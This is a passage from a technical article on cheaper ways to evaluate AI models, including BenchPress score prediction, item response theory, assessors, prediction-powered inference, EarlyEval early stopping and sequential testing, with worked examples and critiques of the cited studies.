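The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). With these, the pooled median error was 3.93 points. When the search was limited to cheap benchmarks, it selected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a coding test and two mathematics tests, and the error rose to 4.55 points. Testing all 53,130 sets of five cheap benchmarks lowered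 the error only to 4.47, so the greedy search loses little accuracy.

Both headline errors are too low as estimates for a new model. The search chose the probes using the same 2,604 scores on which it measured the error. When predicting one model's scores, BenchPress also had the full records of all the others, including later versions of the same model. The paper acknowledges the selection problem and advises repeating the search whenever the matrix changes.

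The error calculation also counts each probe score as a perfect prediction. Five probes on 84 models account for at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%. If 16% of the errors are zero by definition, the overall median is the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress predicted. The effect is moderate here, but it grows with the share of scores revealed.

Smola avoided the selection problem by choosing probes on one group of models and testing them on another, across eleven score matrices. The method he recommends is called *facility location*, after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It selects the set of probes *A* that maximises

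*F*(*A*) = sum over all benchmarks *j* of the highest correlation between *j* and any probe in *A*

with negative correlations counted as zero. Each benchmark thus needs one good stand-in among the probes. A greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value of *F*. The guarantee applies to the estimated correlations, so it does not limit the prediction error on a new model.

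An older approach from sensor placement picks the tests whose results are jointly most uncertain. Smola illustrates how this differs from facility location with three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other related tests, a noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Facility location picks a chemistry test and then the average, which together represent six of the seven tests. The older approach picks a chemistry test and then the outlier, because the chemistry result doesn't help predict the outlier's. Running the outlier removes a lot of uncertainty, but only about its own result.

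In the experiments, facility location was never significantly worse than sensor-placement methods or simple baselines, and it was significantly better in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons. However, it doesn't make an outlier test predictable, so a team that needs that test's result has to run it.

### Preserving the order of models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether BenchPress keeps models in the right order by replacing the hidden scores on each benchmark with predictions and checking pairs of models in which at least one score was a prediction. BenchPress ordered a median of 92.1% of pairs correctly across benchmarks when the true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% when all pairs without a tie were included.

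The difference between these figures suggests that close pairs are hard to order. Of 589,830 pairs, 135,740 were less than five points apart. If the published percentages applied to all pairs pooled, BenchPress would have ordered only about 56% of the close ones correctly, little better than chance. This is a rough estimate because the percentages are medians across benchmarks.

Much of the success with distant pairs comes from general ability. In another experiment, where only the target model's probe scores were visible, GPQA Diamond alone correctly ordered 78.9% of the pairs that differed by at least five points. Ten probes raised this to 88.9%, though revealed scores again counted as correct.

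Picking out the best models is harder. The predicted top tenth of a benchmark's leaderboard contained 72.4% of the models actually in the top tenth. A team that tested only the predicted top tenth in full would miss about a quarter of the best models, although some of these would be barely better than the models that replaced them.

### Predicting new releases

In the tests so far, the training data could include models newer than the one being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a more realistic test on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each target model, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed some of the target's scores at random and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

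The revealed scores again count as zero error, and here they are a large part of the total. Suppose a model has 30 scores and BenchPress is given ten of them. Ten of the 30 errors are then zero, so the median lies between the fifth and sixth smallest of the 20 real errors. Three-quarters of the actual predictions therefore have larger errors than the reported median.

The results for individual models fit this explanation. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, and its reported error with ten revealed is 0.5 points. With ten zeros among the 21 errors, the median is the smallest of the eleven errors from actual predictions. The three models with at least 65 scores give a better idea of the accuracy, because ten zeros lower the median less when there are more errors.

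| Model | Scores on record | Error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Knowing more scores does reduce the error, but going beyond five helps much less than the fall from 4.83 to 2.57 suggests. The error with five known scores is less distorted. For a model with 34 scores, the median number among the 27 models, that error is at about the 43rd percentile of the real errors.

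The cutoff is also based on the models' release dates rather than the dates their scores were published. A new model's announcement often includes new scores for older models, and BenchPress could train on these even though a team testing the new model before release would not have had them. On the other hand, the revealed scores were chosen at random, and a team that carefully chose which benchmarks to run first might get better predictions.

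*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on an earlier BenchPress matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The study held out whole models and revealed their available scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method, did little better than predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on artificial tables, had 23% lower error than kernel ridge regression when 15 benchmarks were selected.

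This does not directly contradict the BenchPress results, since neither method is BenchPress. About two-thirds of the matrix was empty, so many models had scores on only a few of the selected benchmarks. Smola describes the same matrix as too sparse to estimate the correlations between benchmarks reliably. Large misses also raise the study's root-mean-square error but have little effect on a median.

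### What makes a score easier to predict

The typical error varies about fortyfold across the 84 models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the errors with characteristics of the models and benchmarks, and removed parts of the training data to see whether the predictions got worse.

A benchmark is easier to predict when many models have scores on it, when those scores are close together, and when another benchmark correlates strongly with it. The correlated benchmark can cover a different subject. Removing all other benchmarks in the target's category had no detectable effect on the prediction error, so a mathematics score can be predictable without other mathematics scores.

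Strong correlations are common in the matrix, but some are probably accidental. For 127 of 132 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found another with a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative. They required only five models to have scores on both benchmarks, and a search through more than a hundred benchmarks will turn up some high correlations among five models by chance. The correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, is based on five models, all frontier models. A suite of safety tests was the hardest benchmark to match, and its strongest correlation with any other was 0.62.

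A model's scores are easier to predict when many of its other scores are known and when another model has very similar scores. BenchPress also predicted more accurately for stronger models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Removing other models from the same company made no statistically significant difference, but the result for percentage errors was close to significant, so similarities between a company's models may still help somewhat.

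The age of the models in the training data also matters. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided models into three groups by release date and predicted the newest group's other scores from three known scores per model. Training on the middle group gave smaller errors than training on the oldest. If a team skips most of its runs, its predictions will therefore gradually become less accurate unless it keeps adding full results for recent models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) similarly found that methods that predict a benchmark's result from a sample of its items became much less accurate for models stronger than those in the training data.

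### Deciding which predictions to trust

BenchPress has a second component that estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. It uses two kinds of evidence. The first is how much predictions of the same score vary across different settings and a dozen other methods. A wide spread suggests the prediction is less reliable. The second is how well the matrix supports the prediction, based on factors such as the number of scores on record for the model and the benchmark, and the strength of the closest correlations. A small neural network, trained on past errors, combines this evidence into a risk score. All of its inputs are available before the run.

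The ranking works well. The median error is 4.63 points across all predictions, but it falls to 3.10 for the 60% ranked least risky, 2.51 for the least risky 40% and 1.83 for the least risky 20%.

Skipping the runs in this most trusted fifth may not save much. Predictions are safest for benchmarks where many models have been scored and the scores are similar. These benchmarks are often cheap to run or nearly solved, and their results would seldom change a decision. Checking this would require data on what each skipped run would have cost and what decision depended on it, and the test includes neither.

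A median also doesn't show how large the worst half of the errors are, and these include the ones that cause false skips. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a better indication with prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true score with a stated probability. They divide each past error by its risk score, find the value that 90% of these ratios stay below, and multiply it by the new prediction's risk score. The interval extends this far above and below the prediction.

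The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide. For a predicted score of 62%, a typical interval would run from about 48% to 76%, and roughly one true score in ten would fall outside its interval. If a company releases only models that score above 50%, a prediction of 62% does not rule out a failure, even though the median error is below five points.

The intervals narrow slowly as a benchmark accumulates results. In an experiment with 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid most of each benchmark's scores and then revealed them in stages. The median width of the 80% interval was 32 points with scores from five models and 23 points with scores from 20. Predictions for expensive new agent benchmarks, which tend to have few results, would therefore be among the least certain.

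## Predicting single test items and running only part of a benchmark

A team that needs more precision than BenchPress's 27-point intervals provide can run some of the target benchmark's items and estimate the model's results on the rest. If a model solves about 60 of 100 randomly chosen items, the 90% interval for its score is about 16 points wide. More elaborate methods use earlier models' results to get the same precision from fewer items.

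### Assessors

An assessor is a predictor that estimates the probability that a given AI system will succeed on a given item. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. To save runs, an assessor has to work from the question alone, before the system answers. Averaging its probabilities over all of a benchmark's items gives a predicted score.

The simplest assessors learn from one system's results, so each new system must first answer thousands of items. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) reduced the number to 100 by training one assessor on the results of many earlier models.

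One method trains an assessor to predict whether a model will solve a given item, using item-level records of earlier models and 100 reference items picked from the test items. Each pair of an earlier model and an item is one training example. The features are the model's passes and failures on the reference items and an embedding of the item's text, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The label is whether the model solved the item. To assess a new model, a team runs it on the 100 reference items, then gives the assessor those results and the text of each remaining item.

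Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this with 30 models on 4,285 items from HELM-Lite, a reduced version of HELM, and with 14 OpenAI models on 37,529 reasoning questions. To make the test models as different as possible from the training models, they held out all the Claude and Llama models on HELM-Lite and all four versions of GPT-4 on the reasoning questions. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

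The study measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the assessor gives a randomly chosen solved item a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC does not measure calibration, so an assessor that gave every solved item a 51% chance of success and every failed item 49% would have an AUC of 1, although its probabilities would be badly wrong.

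When the test items came from the same datasets as the training items, the shared assessor did only slightly worse than assessors built separately for each test model from its results on thousands of items. Random reference items worked about as well as those selected by clustering or factor analysis. In one experiment, accuracy peaked at around 30 reference items.

The assessor was much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. When Pacchiardi and colleagues held out whole groups of datasets, such as arithmetic or legal questions, accuracy generally fell. No method was consistently best, and on some groups even the assessors built for a single model did poorly. One assessor that used random reference items had an AUC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. This kind of assessor can therefore predict the remaining results on a familiar benchmark, but it is unreliable on a new one.

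Testing an assessor requires guarding against leakage from the test data into the training data. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes splitting the records by item, so that all models' results on the same item go into either the training data or the test data, never both. Otherwise the assessor could learn from other models' results that a particular question is hard, which it could not do for a new question.

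### Item response theory

If earlier models have already taken the benchmark, a predictor can use each item's record directly and ignore its text. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from research on human examinations, does this by estimating an ability for each model and two properties for each item. In its common two-parameter form,

probability of success = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the S-curve. The model's ability is *θ*, and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance rises with ability.

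For an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, a model with ability 1.5 has a success probability of σ(2 × 0.5) = σ(1), or 73%. A model with ability 0 has a success probability of σ(−2), or 12%. Fitting software searches for the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that best reproduce the recorded passes and failures of all earlier models.

For a new model, the item values stay fixed and only *θ* is unknown. The team runs a few items, finds the *θ* that best fits the results, and uses the formula to predict the rest. The most useful items for estimating *θ* have high *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an item's result narrows down *θ*. In the two-parameter form, it equals *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of success. The table compares three items for a model with ability 1.

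| Item | *a* | *b* | Probability of success | Fisher information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well matched | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Too easy | 2 | −2 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| Blurred | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |

The easy item provides almost no information about ability because the model was nearly certain to pass it. The blurred item has the right difficulty, but its result depends only weakly on ability, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous. The standard error of *θ*, its typical estimation error, is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.25 takes 16 well-matched items or 256 blurred ones. Ndzomga's filter for agent tasks of medium difficulty follows similar reasoning, because *P* × (1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is 50%.

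### Choosing which items to run

Two systems from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, use IRT to select a fixed subset of items. As Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it, tinyBenchmarks represents each item by several numbers instead of a single difficulty and groups similar items into clusters. It runs the item at the centre of each cluster, then estimates the score on the whole benchmark. Metabench covers six benchmarks and has records of more than 5,000 models, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). It first removes items from each benchmark at random, then selects from the remaining items by their Fisher information.

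A fixed subset contains items that are too easy for some models and too hard for others. Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al., 2025) therefore selects items separately for each model, as some computer-based school tests do. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, runs the item that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. A model that answers correctly usually gets a harder item next.

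In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks, redefining ability as a tendency to respond safely. They fitted the item values on some models, then checked whether a small selection of items gave ten other models the same ranking as the full benchmark. To reach a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means an identical order, the method needed at least 80% fewer items on every benchmark where it could reach that level. On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed 99.9% fewer, or about six of the 5,694 items. A fixed subset needed 80% to 99.8% fewer items.

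A rank correlation of 0.9 among ten models still allows substantial mistakes. If the method ranked the least safe model seventh instead of last and otherwise kept the order, the correlation would be 0.93. Two of the benchmarks had records for only 29 models, so holding out ten leaves 19 passes or failures from which to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination.

Savings relative to the full benchmark also do not show that a selection method helps, because running 100 random items out of 1,000 saves 90% too. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) more usefully compares selected items with the same number of random ones, using two versions of the Fisher criterion. The version that allowed for uncertainty in the item values usually beat the one that did not, but neither reliably beat random selection at recovering the full benchmark's ranking, whatever the subset size. One likely reason is that the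 most informative items are those that separate models best, while the full score also depends on many ordinary ones. Together with Pacchiardi and colleagues' result for reference items, this finding makes a random subset a sensible default.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) says that one adaptive IRT method needs up to 90% fewer items, but that such methods typically require item values fitted in advance, which a new benchmark may lack. These values can also become outdated as models improve.

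### Describing items by what they demand

Predicting results on a new benchmark requires features that carry over from one test to another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed describing each item by the abilities it demands. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each with levels from 0 to 5+. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

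For example, a puzzle that describes how five groups overlap and asks what follows about the first and the last might get level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o assigned the levels for the 16,108 items in ADeLe, a collection drawn from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, GPT-4o's levels had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people agreed on.

A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Unlike an ability in IRT, this number does not change when researchers add other models to the data. Researchers also only need to annotate a new item, without collecting earlier models' results on it.

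Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor to predict the results of each of 15 models, using the 19 numbers as features. They compared this approach with using word embeddings as features and with fine-tuning a small Llama model on the text of the questions. The table gives the average AUC, weighted towards stronger models, followed by the calibration error in percentage points.

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
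| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand levels | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |
| Text, with a fine-tuned model | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels' only advantage over fine-tuning was better calibration, but they held up better on new benchmarks. Calibration matters most for predicting a whole benchmark, because the predicted score is an average of probabilities. The error on a single benchmark may be much larger than the overall error across 20 benchmarks.

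Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform, even on unfamiliar tasks. In the 2025 version, 0.88 is the AUC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not the percentage of correct predictions, and the AUC falls to 0.83 on new benchmarks. The fall was larger for reasoning models, from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Stronger models would require more levels on the scales and harder questions in the collection.

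The method can reduce evaluation runs only after a new model has been tested on the annotated items, because its assessor is trained on that model's own results. The same assessor can then predict the model's results on further benchmarks. The annotated items are text questions with little interaction, so the study provides little evidence about agents.

### Correcting the predictions with a random sample

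All these predictors can be systematically wrong about a new model. A team can correct for this by running a random sample of the items and measuring how far off the predictions are. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use the following estimate of the average score:

estimate = (1/*T*) × sum over all *T* items of [*G* + (*H* − *G*) × *ξ*/*π*]

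*G* is the predicted result for an item and *H* the measured one. The team measures each item with probability *π*, and *ξ* is 1 if it does and 0 if not. With *π* = 0.1, the prediction error on each measured item counts ten times, to represent the items the team did not measure. *ξ*/*π* averages 1 over all possible random draws, so the *G*s cancel out on average, leaving only the true results. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictor is useless.

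Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and an assessor predicts that a new model will pass 700 of them. The team runs 100 items at random, with these results:

| | Model passed | Model failed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to pass | 55 | 13 | 68 |
| Predicted to fail | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The assessor predicted ten passes too many in the sample, which corresponds to 100 too many in the whole benchmark. The corrected estimate is therefore (700 − 100)/1,000, or 60%, whereas the sample alone would have given 58%. The two estimates differ because the assessor predicted a pass rate of 68% for the sample but 70% for the benchmark, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average.

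The correction also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error for *n* measured items out of *N* is √(*s*²/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*)), where *s*² is the variance of the results for a plain sample and the variance of the prediction errors for the corrected estimate. The results have a variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points. The prediction errors are −1 for 13 items, +1 for three and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.16 − 0.10² = 0.15, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. A plain sample would need about 150 items to be as precise.

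A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the assessor had tossed a coin for each item, the standard error would have been about 6.7 points, which is larger than if the team had ignored the predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues also use an adjustment called power tuning, which gives the predictions less weight when they are poor.

The correction works only if the team selects the measured items at random, with a known, nonzero probability for every item. A team that runs only the items that are most informative under IRT learns nothing about the assessor's errors on the others. The assessor also must not have used the sampled results, or its errors on them will look too small. A team that uses Pacchiardi and colleagues' method therefore needs a random sample separate from the reference items.

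### How many items to measure

Angelopoulos and colleagues also worked out what share of items to measure for the most precise estimate within a budget. If every item has the same chance of selection, the best share is

*p* = √(*c* × *M*/(*V* − *M*))

where *c* is the cost of a prediction divided by the cost of a measurement, *M* is the predictor's mean squared error and *V* is the variance of the true results. When *M* is at least *V*/(1 + *c*), the predictions are not worth their cost, and the team should measure every item it uses. The rule assumes an unlimited supply of items. With a fixed benchmark and very cheap predictions, a team can simply predict every item and measure as many as it can afford.

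In the example, the assessor was wrong on 16% of the items, so *M* is 0.16, and *V* is about 0.24 for a model that scores 60%. If a prediction costs 1% as much as a measurement, the best share is √(0.01 × 0.16/0.08), or 14%, and the team spends about 24% less than it would on a plain random sample with the same precision. If a prediction costs 10% as much, the best share is 45% and the saving is almost zero. The saving can't exceed 1 − *M*/*V*, which is a third in this example, even if predictions are free.

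Sampling uncertain items more often can help further. Under the *active* rule, the chance *π* of measuring an item is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, and the team always measures items above a set level of uncertainty. For a calibrated assessor that predicts success with probability *g*, the expected squared error is *g*(1 − *g*), so the team should measure an item with a 50% prediction about 3.6 times as often as one with a 98% prediction. Dividing by *π* in the estimate corrects for the unequal chances.

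Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rules on comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The expensive measurement was a majority vote of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap predictions came from a small model fine-tuned on comparisons between other models. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of five points, the active rule needed about 40% of the usual budget. Most of this saving came from using predictions at all, since the active rule was only slightly better than measuring the best fixed share of items. Its advantage was clearly larger when the researchers kept only the comparisons with the most and least certain predictions. Without data from other models to set the rules, they had to measure the first 200 items in full, and the savings were smaller.

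The small model had both answers as input when it predicted the verdict. An assessor meant to avoid running the model under test gets only the question, so it will usually save less. The following rough estimates assume that the model under test solves 60% of the items, that the assessor is well calibrated, and that its scores for solved and failed items follow two bell curves of equal width. Free predictions with an AUC of 0.84, ADeLe's average on familiar tasks, would then save about a third of the measurements. With ADeLe's AUC of 0.75 on new benchmarks, they would save just under a fifth. On SWE-bench Verified, where measuring a task costs roughly $1.40 to $1.90, saving a fifth of a 100-task sample is worth less than $40, so a plain random sample will often do as well once the work of building the assessor is counted.

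## Stopping a run before it ends

Running fewer tasks doesn't reduce the compute each remaining task uses. An agent that has already fixed a bug may take another twenty steps to check the fix, and an agent that is stuck may keep trying until it reaches a limit. EarlyEval, Shi and colleagues' system, stops an attempt once a classifier predicts the outcome with enough confidence, and records the prediction as the result.

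In the 45-step bug fix from the opening section, an observer who had the correct solution could have stopped the attempt at step 23, when the agent corrected the faulty line. EarlyEval's classifiers have to learn from earlier agents' trajectories how to recognise when an outcome is settled.

### Training on unfinished attempts

Shi and colleagues split each recorded trajectory into prefixes, which serve as separate training examples. The first prefix contains only the task, the second adds the agent's first step, and so on, so a 45-step trajectory yields 46 prefixes. Each prefix is labelled with the trajectory's final outcome, even if it ends before the agent found the bug. Each prefix of a *T*-step trajectory has a weight of 1/(*T* + 1), so long trajectories count no more than short ones. Shi and colleagues exclude trajectories of fewer than ten steps.

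The classifiers use 517 features in three families:

- 115 *behavioural* features describe how the agent works. They include the number of edits and tests so far, the steps since the last edit, repeated actions, the types of error that have appeared, and whether the number of failing tests is going down.
- 320 *textual* features summarise the words in the task description, the agent's actions and the output it received.
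- 82 *reference* features describe the official solution and how far the agent's work overlaps with it, for example in the files it has touched. Of the three benchmarks in the study, only SWE-bench Verified publishes solutions, so the other two do without this family.

The classifiers come from LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and adds a small amount to a score, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the previous ones. Scoring a prefix takes less than a millisecond on one processor core, so EarlyEval can do it after every step.

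One classifier predicts success and another predicts failure. Shi and colleagues argue that this lets evidence for the two outcomes build up independently. That is doubtful, because both classifiers learn from the same prefixes with the same features and settings, but with the labels reversed. Their probabilities should therefore add up to nearly 100%, and a single classifier would probably do about as well if it stopped attempts when the predicted chance of success was above 95% or below 5%.

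The raw scores are not reliable probabilities, so Shi and colleagues adjust them by *Platt scaling*:

*p* = σ(*a* × logit(*ŝ*) + *b*)

Here *ŝ* is the raw score, and the logit, which BenchPress also uses, is the inverse of the S-curve σ. The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to the outcomes of the 15% of training trajectories not used to train the trees. If *a* were 0.6 and *b* were 0, a raw score of 99% would have a logit of 4.6, and multiplying that by 0.6 would give 2.76, which converts back to 94%. The adjustment keeps the scores in the same order but affects which of them reach a fixed threshold.

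EarlyEval has one threshold for the predicted probability of success and another for the predicted probability of failure. It stops the attempt at the first step where either probability reaches its threshold. If neither does, the attempt ends normally and the benchmark scores it. With both thresholds at 0.95, an attempt with a 0.94 probability of success would continue.

### How often the predictions were right

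Shi and colleagues collected 21,678 trajectories from public sources, covering 16 models on SWE-bench Verified, 22 models on Toolathlon (108 tasks that require many different tools), and 37 combinations of model and scaffold on TerminalBench (89 command-line tasks). For each agent, they tested classifiers trained on all the other agents' trajectories. On TerminalBench, some of those other agents shared the agent's model or scaffold, so the researchers ran the test twice, once after removing every training trajectory that used the same model and once after removing every one that used the same scaffold.

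The table gives the results at the thresholds they recommend.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in an agent's score, points | Correct success stops | Correct failure stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 | 82.7% | 89.4% |
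| TerminalBench, unseen scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 | no stops | 96.6% |

Stopping an agent's run early saves a larger share of input tokens than of steps, because the agent resends its growing history to the model at every step and so the last steps use the most input tokens. The bill probably falls by a smaller share than the token count, because providers discount repeated text.

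The small change in scores on SWE-bench Verified is partly because some errors cancel out. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the success classifier stopped 204 and was wrong about 12 of them, while the failure classifier stopped 144 and was wrong about five. Together, these 17 errors raise the average score by only about 0.8 points. A team that keeps item-level records should therefore mark which outcomes were predicted, or the incorrect ones will become wrong labels for the next predictor.

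A team could catch many of the false passes by running the benchmark's own tests whenever the success classifier would stop a run. This uses no model tokens, and if the tests fail, the agent can continue. It doesn't help with runs stopped for predicted failure, because code that fails at step 20 may pass at step 40.

The order of the agents hardly changed. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 16 kept their rank, and the rank correlation was 0.991. The average agent's score rose by 0.8 points, but the scores of the top three fell by 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

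### Thresholds and unfamiliar scaffolds

For each benchmark, Shi and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that kept the average change in scores within about two points. They chose these thresholds from the same results they report, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic for a new agent.

A threshold that works well on one benchmark may work poorly on another. With a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval saved 26.0% of steps on SWE-bench Verified, 13.4% on Toolathlon, and 1.3% on TerminalBench with an unseen scaffold. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would have saved 63.4% of steps on SWE-bench Verified, but the average change in scores would have risen to 4.1 points. A team needs some complete runs of its own to choose a sensible threshold.

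The failure classifier is more reliable than the success classifier at every recommended threshold. Part of its advantage may come from the benchmarks, since failure is easier to predict when most attempts fail. But the success classifier is unreliable on unfamiliar scaffolds, even at a stricter threshold. On TerminalBench with the scaffold unseen, only 65.6% of its stops were correct at a threshold of 0.95, where a well-calibrated classifier would have been right at least 95% of the time. It stopped only 0.6% of attempts, or about 40, so the exact figure is uncertain and the effect on scores is small.

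The likely reason is that a scaffold affects the agent's pacing, such as how many commands it combines in one step and when it runs tests. The behavioural features measure this pacing, and the classifiers depend on them most. When Shi and colleagues removed them on SWE-bench Verified, the share of steps saved fell from 26.0% to 16.4%. Removing the reference features only reduced it to 24.7%, and removing the text made no real difference. The constants in Platt scaling are also fitted on familiar scaffolds, so they can't correct for a new one.

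An unfamiliar scaffold does less harm if a team uses the failure classifier alone, as Shi and colleagues did when they ranked agents on TerminalBench and Toolathlon. With an unseen scaffold, this saved 12.7% of steps, and the rank correlation was 0.994. The SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon results don't measure the effect of an unfamiliar scaffold, because all the agents on each benchmark used the same one.

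EarlyEval also needs finished attempts on the same benchmark. The classifiers' training data usually includes other agents' attempts at the same task, so they can learn which tasks are hard. They can't do this for a benchmark that nobody has run. Shi and colleagues recommend the system for repeated tests during development, but advise running agents to completion for any published score.

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classifier to save energy when an agent works for a user on a laptop. The classifier predicts only failure, since a user whose task is going well needs the agent to finish. Its main features are the probabilities the model assigned to its least likely words, which may indicate uncertainty. With a small Qwen model, it reduced the energy wasted on failed attempts by 15% to 20%, and the agent lost less than 5% of the tasks it would have solved.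 EarlyEval doesn't use word probabilities, but evaluators who run an open model themselves could add them. But Pham and colleagues train a separate classifier for each agent, so their results are little evidence of how well the method would work for an agent without past records.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A team can also stop early without predicting any outcomes. If it plans to test a model on 1,000 questions and the score is precise enough after 300, it can cancel the other 700. This statistical stopping needs no records of earlier models, and every recorded outcome is a real measurement. It skips whole attempts, whereas EarlyEval cuts some attempts short.

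The difficulty is that checking the results repeatedly increases the risk of a false conclusion. Suppose two models are equally good, and a team tests for a difference five times as the data come in, accepting a 5% chance of error each time. It will find a difference that doesn't exist about 14% of the time. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, address this with a method from clinical trials called group sequential testing. After each batch of questions, they calculate

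*Z* = (score of A − score of B) / √(*v*/*N*)

where *N* is the number of questions so far and *v* is an estimate of the variance of the results. A single test at the 5% level would declare a difference when *Z* is beyond ±1.96. The Pocock correction, which they use, sets a stricter limit that stays the same at every check. For five checks it is about ±2.41, which brings the overall risk back to 5%. The team has to fix the maximum number of checks in advance.

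The same correction works with stopping rules for different purposes. A team can stop when one model is clearly better than another, when two models are close enough to count as equal, when a score is clearly above or below a required level, or when a useful improvement has become unlikely. It can also stop when the score is precise enough or when more questions would barely improve the precision. Arviv and colleagues simulated these rules using the records of 206 models that work with images and text.

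Optstop is a stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It is for evaluations that repeat each question several times. As *Knowing When to Stop* explains, optstop calculates a *credible interval*, a range that should contain the model's true success rate with a stated probability, here 97%. If the interval runs from *L* to *U*, the main rule is to stop when

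*U* − *L* < *δ*

With *δ* set to 0.05, the estimate is meant to be within about 2.5 points of the true rate. Optstop applies the rule to the repetitions of each question and to the benchmark as a whole. A second rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wide.

| Rule for stopping | Saving | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score known to within 2.5 points either way | 80% of questions | Arviv and colleagues |
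| More questions barely improve precision | 44% | Arviv and colleagues |
| One of two models clearly better | usually at least 60% if they differ by over 2 points, usually nothing if by under 1.2 | Arviv and colleagues |
| New model at least 2 points better, or unlikely to be | 37% | Arviv and colleagues |
| Score below 60, or known to within 2 points either way | 70% | Arviv and colleagues |
| 97% interval under 5 points wide, or no longer shrinking | 57–97% of planned attempts | *Knowing When to Stop* |

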